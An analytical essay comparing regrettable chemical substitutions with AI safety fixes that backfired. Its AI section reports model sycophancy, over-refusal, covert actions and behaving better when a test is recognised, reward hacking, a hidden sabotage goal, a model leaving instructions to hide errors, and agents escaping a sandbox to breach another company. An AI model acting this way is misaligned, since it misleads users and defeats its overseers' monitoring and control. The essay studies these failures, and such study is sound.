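Assessors should decide how to treat missing data before they see which option benefits. If they count a gap as the worst possible result, well-studied poisons may score better than safer chemicals with less data. Ignoring gaps favors untested chemicals. The National Research Council advises against rejecting a promising option because of a gap that someone could fill later. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the missing value from close chemical relatives, mark it as an estimate, and check whether changing it would change the choice.

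**Choose.** The National Research Council calls an alternative safer if it is no worse on the problem that prompted the search and does less harm overall. It leaves the weighing of different harms to whoever commissions the assessment. For brake cleaners, the comparison around 2000 looked roughly like this:

| | Chlorinated solvents | Hexane blends | Water-based cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger to mechanics | Possible cancer; organ damage | Nerve damage, sometimes permanent | Skin irritation or burns if not pH-neutral |
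| Fire | Low risk | Highly flammable | Usually none |
| Main route of exposure | Breathing vapour | Breathing vapour | Skin contact |
| Wider environment | Polluted water and soil | Smog | Waste water |
| Proven in use | Yes | Yes | Yes, at about half of repair shops |

After the switch, someone has to monitor for harm that the assessment missed. In the hexane case, doctors could have tested mechanics' nerve function and measured a breakdown product of n-hexane in their urine.

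Screening for health hazards would have caught n-hexane, because it requires only a search of the medical literature. The assessor could then have chosen another option from the list. *n-Hexane use in Vehicle Repair*, the June 2001 warning from the California Department of Health Services, says that some water-based cleaners work as well as solvents and that the equipment can pay for itself in three months to a year. However, most of the evidence for these cleaners comes from the late 1990s, so an assessor in 1990 may have had fewer options.

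### The comparison that California made

California's air-pollution regulator, the Air Resources Board, compared alternatives before banning the chlorinated solvents. State law required the board to consider them. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons for the Proposed Airborne Toxic Control Measure*, issued in March 2000, describes a survey sent to 25,000 repair shops and visits to 158. The board's staff anticipated one regrettable substitution. Banning perchloroethylene alone could lead manufacturers to use methylene chloride or trichloroethylene, so the staff proposed banning all three.

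The staff expected many shops to switch to other solvent sprays. They reviewed the ingredients that shops reported using and expected no adverse health effects from any except the three they were banning. They were concerned about benzene until they found that only one product contained it, at less than 2 per cent. Hexane was almost certainly among the ingredients they reviewed, because between 30 and 65 per cent of non-chlorinated brake cleaners sold in the state from 1990 to 2002 were at least a quarter hexane.

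Another state department had known about the first mechanic since December 1998. The Board's risk calculations concentrated on cancer among people living or working near repair shops, the problem that had prompted the ban. The Board collected far more information than EPA had for MTBE and still missed a poison described in textbooks, which suggests that a legal duty to compare alternatives is not enough.

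Wilson (2001), in *Environmental Regulations and Occupational Hazards in the Automotive Repair Industry*, warned that the ban might push some of the 5,000 shops still using chlorinated products towards hexane. He recommended that regulators consider workers' health and the environment together. Any rise in hexane use seems to have been brief, since the later study dates the sale of these blends to between 1990 and 2002.

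### Where the law requires a comparison

The best-known legal requirement to assess alternatives is authorisation under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. The EU puts a substance of very high concern on a list and sets a date after which nobody may use it without permission. A company that wants to keep using it must analyse the alternatives. If the company cannot show that it controls the risk adequately, it can get permission only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Each permission has a review date.

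This arrangement requires the company that wants to keep using a hazardous substance to assess the alternatives, but that company also has good reason to conclude that none will do. In 2016 the European Commission authorised the sale of two lead-based pigments for uses including paint and road markings. Sweden challenged the decision in court, arguing that alternatives were already on the market. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that no alternatives existed, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2021. Companies that apply for authorisation in time may also keep using a substance while they wait for a decision.

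The Commission promised to revise REACH in 2020. It postponed the proposal several times, most recently after its own review board criticised the supporting analysis in September 2025. The existing authorisation rules therefore still applied in 2026.

Massachusetts has taken a milder approach since 1989. Companies that use large amounts of listed toxic chemicals must report their use and draw up plans for reducing it, but they do not have to carry out the plans. A state institute helps them find and test alternatives. By the state's count, the companies cut their use by about 40 per cent in the programme's first decade, after allowing for changes in production. There was no comparison group, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway. The total covers only listed chemicals, so it would fall even if a company switched to a toxic chemical that isn't listed.

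Under California's Safer Consumer Products programme, which dates from 2013, the state names a product and a chemical in it. Manufacturers must then compare alternatives, remove the chemical or stop selling the product in California. Those that compare alternatives must also submit a plan for carrying out their choice and later confirm that they have done so. The programme has been slow, and its first listing took effect only in 2017.

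These programmes provide some evidence that requiring companies to look for alternatives reduces the use of listed hazards, but none shows that it reduces regrettable substitution. To show that, researchers would have to track what companies used instead and whether it harmed anyone.

### Whether to assess before requiring a change

Lesson 7 of the first Late Lessons report, to compare alternatives, conflicts here with Lesson 12, to avoid paralysis by analysis. The case for assessing first depends on four claims: the options differ greatly in how much harm they do, an assessor can find the differences beforehand, companies will not find or act on them unprompted, and the delay does less harm than the better choice prevents.

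Brake cleaners support the claims that the options differ and that companies need prompting. Water-based and hexane-based cleaners can both clean brakes, but only the hexane-based ones damage nerves. Manufacturers sold hexane cleaners for about 12 years, although the hazard was well documented and the shops that Wilson and colleagues visited relied mainly on open doors for ventilation.

The claim that assessors can find the differences beforehand is weaker. It holds for n-hexane, but a new substitute may have no record to search. This is a problem when the comparison covers only novel chemicals, but it matters less when the list includes older methods, such as washing with water, whose faults people have had time to discover. Assessors can also find that data are missing, which is a reason to prefer a better-understood option or to introduce the new one gradually.

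The most serious objection is that the known harm continues while people study. Its force can be estimated. Let the banned hazard cause harm *B* each year, the substitute that industry would pick unaided *S*, and a better option *A*. Suppose that an assessment takes *t* years, that the chance it leads to the better option is *q*, and that the choice lasts until year *T*. Switching at once causes total harm of *ST*. Waiting causes

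*Bt* + (*S* − *q*(*S* − *A*))(*T* − *t*).

Waiting is therefore better when

*t* < *T* × *q*(*S* − *A*) ÷ (*B* − *S* + *q*(*S* − *A*)).

In the earlier invented solvent example, *B* was 100, *S* was 60 and *A* was 35. If the choice lasts 20 years and the assessment is certain to find the better option, it is worth waiting up to 7.7 years. If the chance of finding it is one in five, the limit is 2.2 years. When the original hazard is much worse, with *B* at 1,000, even a certain improvement justifies a wait of only about six months. Governments should therefore spend less time comparing substitutes for the worst hazards, and more time when the old product and its likely replacement are similarly harmful.

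In California, about 3.4 years passed between the Board ordering its solvent assessment in November 1996 and adopting the ban in April 2000. Repair shops were releasing about 5.2 tons of the three solvents a day, or some 6,500 tons over that time. The Board's highest estimate of cancer risk close to a shop was 110 in a million. If that assumes 70 years of exposure, as such estimates usually do, the delay added about 5 in a million to the cancer risk of the most exposed neighbours. Mechanics breathed in much more, so this understates the harm.

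Makers of the old product can also lengthen an assessment on purpose. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* records objections from the trade association for chlorinated solvents. The association disputed the risk estimates but, according to the Board, would not supply the full report behind its own figures. It also said that water-based cleaning might lead to brake failures, but the Board found no evidence of this. After hearing from both sides, the Board brought the ban forward by 18 months because suitable products were already on sale.

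A completed comparison of alternatives can speed up a ban by countering the claim that nothing else works. Companies gain less from stalling when there is a fixed deadline or when, as under REACH, they lose their use of the substance if they fail to make their case. REACH's weak point is that it lets companies keep using the substance while their applications are pending, which gives them a reason to prefer slow decisions.

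No assessment can find an effect that nobody has imagined, as with CFCs in the 1930s, and the National Research Council accepts that no method can rule out unintended consequences. This limits what assessments can be expected to do, but they are still worth doing because the problems with n-hexane and MTBE and the warming caused by HFCs were all predictable from existing knowledge.

On balance, the argument supports a short comparison of alternatives, with a deadline, while the government is already reducing exposure to the old hazard. It does not support a rule against any change until the comparison is complete.

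### Rules on means and rules on results

A government that has compared the options can require a particular one, or it can set a standard and let companies choose how to meet it. Specifying the substitute makes the most direct use of the assessment. If California had required repair shops to clean brakes with water, no mechanic would have moved to hexane for that job. But an error in the assessment would have affected every shop, and manufacturers would have had little reason to develop anything better. Officials may also know less than the users. A shop that works outdoors in freezing weather may need something other than water.

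Rules that require a result avoid these problems, but only for the results they measure. The smog limits on consumer products let manufacturers choose any recipe, and manufacturers chose blends that met the limits but harmed users. California's furniture standard, which required a flammability result, failed in a similar way and led to a series of flame retardants. A company under such a rule has a reason to find the cheapest product that passes the test, whatever else the product does.

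The American oxygen requirement for petrol combined the faults of both kinds of rule, because it partly fixed the means and also ignored groundwater.

One improvement is to set several requirements at once. A rule for brake cleaners could limit smog-forming vapour, known carcinogens and known nerve poisons, and require that the product clean brakes effectively. Companies could still choose how to meet the rule, and a prior assessment would have identified the harms to measure. A class-based restriction can do part of this by covering the closest chemical relatives of a banned substance, but it would not have covered hexane, which is not closely related to perchloroethylene.

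The choice also depends on how well officials understand the options. Naming a replacement is reasonable when it is clearly safer, already in wide use and suitable for nearly everyone. When the options are new or users differ a great deal, it is better to specify the required result, provided someone checks for effects the rule doesn't cover.

### Monitoring and approvals that expire

When an assessment misses a harm, the remaining protection is to notice it early and be able to change course. Monitoring of brake cleaners was poor. Mechanics used hexane from 1990, but the state didn't hear of its first case until December 1998, almost two years after that patient's symptoms began. It heard then only because one doctor reported the case.

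Small trials reveal only common harms. If a substitute injures one user in 1,000, about 3,000 users would have to be examined for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. At that hypothetical rate, about 80 of California's 80,000 mechanics would fall ill, and they would probably see many different doctors who had never seen the condition. Monitoring therefore works better when the assessment has already identified the symptoms to look for. For n-hexane, these would have been numb hands and feet, which a doctor could easily attribute to diabetes or alcohol.

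A time-limited approval expires on a set date unless the company shows that it should continue. Regulators then do not have to prove harm to act, and companies know from the start that they may have to change again. But a firm may keep using the old hazard rather than invest in new equipment for a substitute it might lose in seven years. Longer approvals for better-understood substitutes would reduce this problem.

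Neither measure helps much when the harm appears only after the approval has expired, as with asbestos, or when it cannot be reversed. If hexane sprays are withdrawn, the vapour clears from a workshop within minutes and most of the n-hexane leaves the body within days, although damaged nerves may never recover. TFA from refrigerants would stay in the water long after an approval expired, so regulators need stronger evidence before first approving a persistent substance.

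## Fixes to AI systems that brought new failures

AI developers also restrict hazards, usually by training a dangerous behaviour out of a model. The model still has to respond somehow to the requests that used to trigger the behaviour, and its new response is the substitute. Sometimes the substitute is a failure too, such as refusing to answer harmless questions.

### How developers change a model's behaviour

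A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a base model, which has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then shapes it. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A signal can come from people's ratings or from another model that grades the answers. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

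Each signal only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing what the developer intended. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Developers can also change the system around the model instead of the model itself. They may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or add a classifier (a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers).

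### Refusal and over-refusal

Developers trained chatbots to refuse requests for instructions on making bombs or drugs, but the chatbots also began refusing harmless requests that looked dangerous, a failure called over-refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe this problem in the company's models in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The models were trained to judge the intention behind a request and then either answer in full or refuse. This works badly for a question about viruses, which could come from a student or from someone planning an attack, because a strict rule turns away the student and a loose one may help the attacker.

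Refusal training could also fail to stop dangerous answers. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when a user asked, as if for an engineering calculation, how to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It refused when a request for the same details began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI replaced outright refusal with "safe completions", which aim to give as much help as the safety rules allow. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores an answer's safety *s* and another its helpfulness *h*, each from 0 to 1. The reward is

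*r* = *h* × *s*.

In a made-up example, full bomb-making instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a general explanation with safety advice earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the most helpful answer that is still safe.

OpenAI tested the method in a controlled experiment with two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model wrote each one.

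| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controlled experiment: answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment: judged more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |

The controlled experiment is the better evidence for the method. It shows a large gain in helpfulness at about the same level of safety. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's content policy, which matters because the company had also relaxed its policy on wrongdoing. An automated grader applying the new rules might accept answers that the old ones forbade.

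Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. On clearly malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point out of four, but part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. Safety scores fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, which Yuan and colleagues think involved less serious harm.

The experiment compared safe completions only with refusal training. Researchers had already proposed other ways to balance helpfulness and safety, such as training a model to be helpful while keeping harm below a set limit. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on more constructive answers. Its method keeps the refusal but adjusts the model's internal activity so that the model also gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

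Developers report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in the system cards that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 per cent of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 99.78 per cent in Anthropic's tests, but it also refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for the smaller Sonnet 4.5.

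The 2026 system cards show that models can sometimes refuse harmful requests more reliably without refusing many harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

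Anthropic gave the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that they would block some legitimate work. Even so, these classifiers blocked fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch.

Wrongly refusing a student's question is much less serious than helping someone build a weapon, so refusal training was probably an improvement overall. It was regrettable in the narrower sense only if developers could have used something like safe completions earlier. OpenAI says outright refusal suited early models such as GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models can make finer distinctions. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own earlier policy.

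### Training on approval

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Training a model on people's ratings can encourage it, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a more accurate one.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, according to VentureBeat (2025). Users found that the updated model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones, and OpenAI found that it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

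OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

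The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker compared the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could have caused the flattery. However, OpenAI had also edited the prompt as an emergency fix, so these differences do not show what caused the problem.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company could not measure how much the GPT‑4o update had increased it. The update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version in those few days.

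OpenAI compared the update with the existing model by giving it to a small group of users and measuring how much they liked it. But this test used much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so if people's approval was a misleading measure in training, it was likely to be misleading in the test too. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests.

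The GPT-4o update was an ordinary product fault, not a failed safety fix, because it was meant to improve ChatGPT's personality and not to remove a hazard. The fault was more serious because it broke a safety rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model's sycophancy clearly contradicted the company's written specification, which has a section on avoiding it.

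Training on approval more broadly is closer to a safety fix, because developers also use human ratings to align models with what people want. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models to please simulated users, half of whom would reward harmful encouragement. When one user who hoped to work as a fashion model asked about smoking to stay thin, the AI replied, "you'd be a fool not to try".

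Larger models were less likely to exploit vulnerable users when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more likely to do so when giving general advice (+0.81). Safe answers could also earn high rewards, so training on approval did not make harmful advice inevitable.

Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test did predict this when the model had to infer from the user's wording what the user wanted to hear. The models were small, and another AI model played the users, so the numbers may not carry over to ChatGPT. Still, the result supports OpenAI's decision to test for sycophancy directly.

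Reducing sycophancy can also have side effects. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but also mentioned "wet blanket" responses, meaning discouraging ones.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training AI models not to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. The researchers thought that models were not yet capable of full-blown scheming, so they measured "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or doing badly in tests.

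According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the fix trained models to consult a written set of principles before acting, including a rule against covert actions. The researchers also included examples to prevent over-refusal. They tested the models in more than 180 environments, many of them unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for a smaller model, o4-mini. The Decoder describes a comparison of each model before and after training, but none with a rival method.

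The training also made the models more likely to write in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

A rough calculation shows how far this could explain the result. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that otherwise it still does so 13 per cent of the time, as before the training. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is

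(1 − *a*) × 13 per cent.

For this to equal 0.4 per cent, *a* would have to be about 97 per cent. The original model probably recognised some tests too, so its rate in unrecognised situations was above 13 per cent and *a* would have to be even higher. Test recognition can therefore explain the whole improvement only if the trained model recognised nearly all the tests.

Recognising the tests could still explain much of the trained o3's low rate of covert action. If it recognised 90 per cent of the tests and never acted covertly in those, it would have acted covertly in 4 per cent of the rest, ten times the published rate.

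Other evidence on test recognition is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

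Better tests may not solve this completely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the worrying behaviours arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect it is being tested, however realistic the details.

The training made its own effect harder to measure, though it did not create a new kind of harm as over-refusal did. Similarly, training a model not to mention misconduct in its reasoning can remove the mention without stopping the misconduct.

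The improvement was also fragile. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Safety training suppressed this goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In another, they trained a model for safety and then for performance alone. After the performance training, it acted covertly more often and referred to the safety principles less.

OpenAI was still finding such behaviour a year later. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors from users. Under a pilot announced in November 2026, six Apollo specialists will study such behaviour from inside the company. They can publish independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence they release.

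### Better in chat than in agentic tasks

In late 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learn to cheat in training, which is called reward hacking. As Eshuijs and colleagues summarise it, models that learned to do this in Anthropic's own training environments also became misaligned more generally, both in safety tests and in realistic agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, for example by using software, instead of just replying.

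Anthropic then applied ordinary chat-based safety training. The model behaved better in chat, but problems remained in agentic tasks, so anyone who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the fix had worked. Anthropic also compared other fixes and found that more varied safety training and inoculation prompting both helped. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that context, so that it is less likely to learn to misbehave in general.

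Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, reproduced this pattern on a small scale. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. They tried to prevent this with harmless chat data, either mixed into the training or added afterwards. They then asked each model eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

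| Training of GPT-4o | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Harmful answers with the code format |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in harmless data made the model look safe in the ordinary test, but it still gave harmful answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in code format. Later training on harmless chats worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41 per cent with the code format. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this was ten times higher than the rate without the code format, but it is small compared with the rates for the mixed models. They acknowledge that both fixes can still be worthwhile if developers know their limits.

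Inoculation prompting sometimes made the fault worse rather than just hiding it. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. When a prompt was formatted like the training data, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of replies. With inoculation, seven of the ten models did so in 1 per cent of replies or fewer. But when the researchers included the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

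Under that condition, the fixed model was worse than the original. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour returned only when the instructions were very close to those used in training. Training on the model's own answers or including its reasoning also reduced the problem in some models, but neither eliminated it. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial, so their results are weak evidence of how often a commercial model would fail.

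Evidence from other agentic tests is mixed on whether safety gains last through later training. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut that found safety training survived later training for helpfulness, whereas the safety gains in the Apollo experiment weakened when the researchers trained only for performance. Plaut's study also found that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness works differently in chat and in agentic tasks, so a developer would have to measure it in both.

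### Automated researchers that checked for side effects

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer evidence that developers can fix failures without causing new ones if they check for side effects when choosing a fix. They had teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods, run them and improve on the results for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

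For each failure the agents tried to improve several tests at once. The score for a test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that rises from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined these shares across the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected any method that measurably reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

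For each failure, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the failure in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

Later runs tackled ten failures together on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Fixing one failure could make another worse without anyone noticing, so the researchers added four further checks. A method failed if the trained model

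- refused harmless requests measurably more often than before,
- showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested,
- produced incoherent text more often, which an auditor might mistake for harmlessness, or
- became significantly worse on any of the ten failures.

These checks addressed the two side effects seen in the earlier cases, over-refusal and test recognition. Over-refusal was by far the more common reason for rejection. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 73 of the 340 methods failed a check, 69 of them because they increased over-refusal. The highest-scoring method scored 48.02 but failed because it refused too much, while the best method that passed scored 21.61. Without the over-refusal check, the researchers would have chosen a model that looked more than twice as safe but was less useful.

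The best method that passed may have increased refusals slightly. Its over-refusal score was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model. The difference was within the margin of error that the check allowed.

The number of tests also mattered. When the agents optimised against a single test of resistance to instructions hidden in documents, the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test but only 2 per cent on a related test, and it made the model worse on another. In similar single-test runs on disguised harmful requests, some rejected methods left the model answering as few as 6 per cent of harmless requests, although the researchers required at least 58 per cent.

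One of the agents designed its method for reducing deception to avoid causing a new failure. The target model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia but said otherwise when a user offered a tip for a different answer. Training the model to ignore such added text could also have taught it to ignore legitimate additions, such as a request for a particular format. The agent therefore trained it on pairs of prompts that were identical except for whether a planted claim was true, so that it learned to reject false claims without ignoring everything else.

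Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent in the alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the released version. The researchers again rejected attempts that increased over-refusal or test recognition.

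The automated researchers also needed monitoring, which found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and none became a reported result.

The researchers measured only ten failures and three areas of general ability, so a method could have damaged something they did not measure. They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, the kind of training that eroded the improvement in the Apollo experiment.

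The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a second counter-example, in which researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, covering deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and health advice, and followed helpful instructions as well as before. However, OpenAI was assessing its own method.

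*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. It mainly concerns tasks that are hard to judge, while Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure. They accept that unknown or rare failures are a problem for their method, because the agents have no score to improve until someone writes a test.

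## How far the lesson carries over to AI

The chemical cases suggest an argument about safety fixes for AI:

1. Developers and regulators judge a fix mainly by the failure that prompted it, much as American officials judged MTBE by its effect on the air.
2. A fix can do harm that this measure does not register.
3. Developers can compare several fixes beforehand at an acceptable cost.
4. So developers should compare fixes before adopting one, and governments should do so before requiring one.

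Nobody seems to have published this argument in terms of regrettable substitution, so critics have not tested it as they tested Graham and Wiener's work on risk trade-offs. The closest published work is *AI Safety* (2024), a paper on how safety measures could backfire. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which speeds up progress and brings a dangerous system sooner. Comparing fixes would not prevent this, because the most successful fix would presumably attract the most money. The paper's argument is therefore closer to the case against banning hazards than to the lesson of MTBE.

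### How closely a fix resembles a substitute

*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, warns that policymakers tend to regulate new technologies according to their experience with older ones. It likens this to the mental shortcut of replacing a hard question with an easier one. Drawing lessons about chatbots from petrol additives risks the same mistake.

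MTBE prevented engine knock but also polluted wells. An AI model that refuses harmless questions has instead become worse at its own job, and people would call it a poor product rather than a regrettable substitute. Over-refusal can still hurt someone who needed the answer, but mostly it makes the model less useful. The AI cases most like MTBE are those in which a fix hid a failure or made it worse in some settings, and much of the evidence for these comes from small experiments.

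Comparisons of AI fixes also go out of date much faster, so a developer can't rely on one for years. The properties of a refrigerant do not change, and a careful comparison from 1990 would still be useful. But developers replace their models every few months, and a new model can lose improvements made in an older one. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done for users and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

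Safety training is also harder to confine to one use than a substitute chemical. A government can allow HFC-134a in cars but require isobutane in kitchen refrigerators. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine all of its answers, so a fix meant for one use can affect all the others. Anthropic also found that chat-based training left problems in agentic tasks. Filters and restrictions on what a model can reach are easier to confine to one use, which is a reason to include them in any comparison.

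### Which side effects developers look for

The claim that developers judge a fix mainly by the failure that prompted it was truer a few years ago. Anthropic now reports over-refusal, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased it. But developers already knew about that side effect. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. EPA's 1985 analysis of lead similarly overlooked groundwater.

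AI developers check whether a fix stops the original failure and whether it causes side effects they already know about, so they can still miss a new kind of side effect.

### What a developer can undo

The easier it is to reverse a mistake, the less a developer needs to know in advance. AI covers almost the whole range found among chemicals:

| What may need undoing | Can the developer undo it? | Nearest chemical case |
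|---|---|---|
| A system prompt, a filter or a model on the developer's own computers | Yes, in hours or days | Hexane vapour, which soon clears once spraying stops |
| Training data that a faulty model produced | Only with a record of where the data went | CFCs left in old refrigerators |
| An AI agent's actions on other people's systems | Not by changing the model | Damaged nerves |
| Published weights | No | TFA in groundwater |

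OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A quick return to the old version works best when the change was an ordinary update. If a developer withdraws a bad safety fix, the original failure comes back and the developer still needs a better fix. A refiner who stopped using MTBE by going back to lead would have had the same problem.

Data is harder to trace. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that developers use models to write training examples and to grade other models, so a faulty model can pass its fault to later models trained on its output. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model so they can remove its effects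 if necessary.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and run them. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make people use it or delete the old one. The comparison with a persistent chemical is imperfect, because MTBE keeps spreading underground after people stop using it, while a file does nothing until someone runs it. Most people will probably move to newer models, but those who want the old fault, such as a willingness to help with an attack, have the most reason to keep the old copy. They could also try to remove the fix from a newer model through further training, which can weaken safety gains, as it did in the Apollo experiment.

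The argument for comparing fixes before release is much stronger for published weights than for a model the developer hosts. With a hosted chatbot, the developer may learn more by releasing a fix to a few users and watching closely than by testing for another month.

### Testing fixes

Developers can test fixes much faster than toxicologists can test chemicals. Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried dozens of fixes in a few days, while a rat cancer study takes years.

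Developers can also rerun a past failure with a different safeguard in place, whereas a chemist cannot rerun a petrol leak with a different additive in the fuel. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

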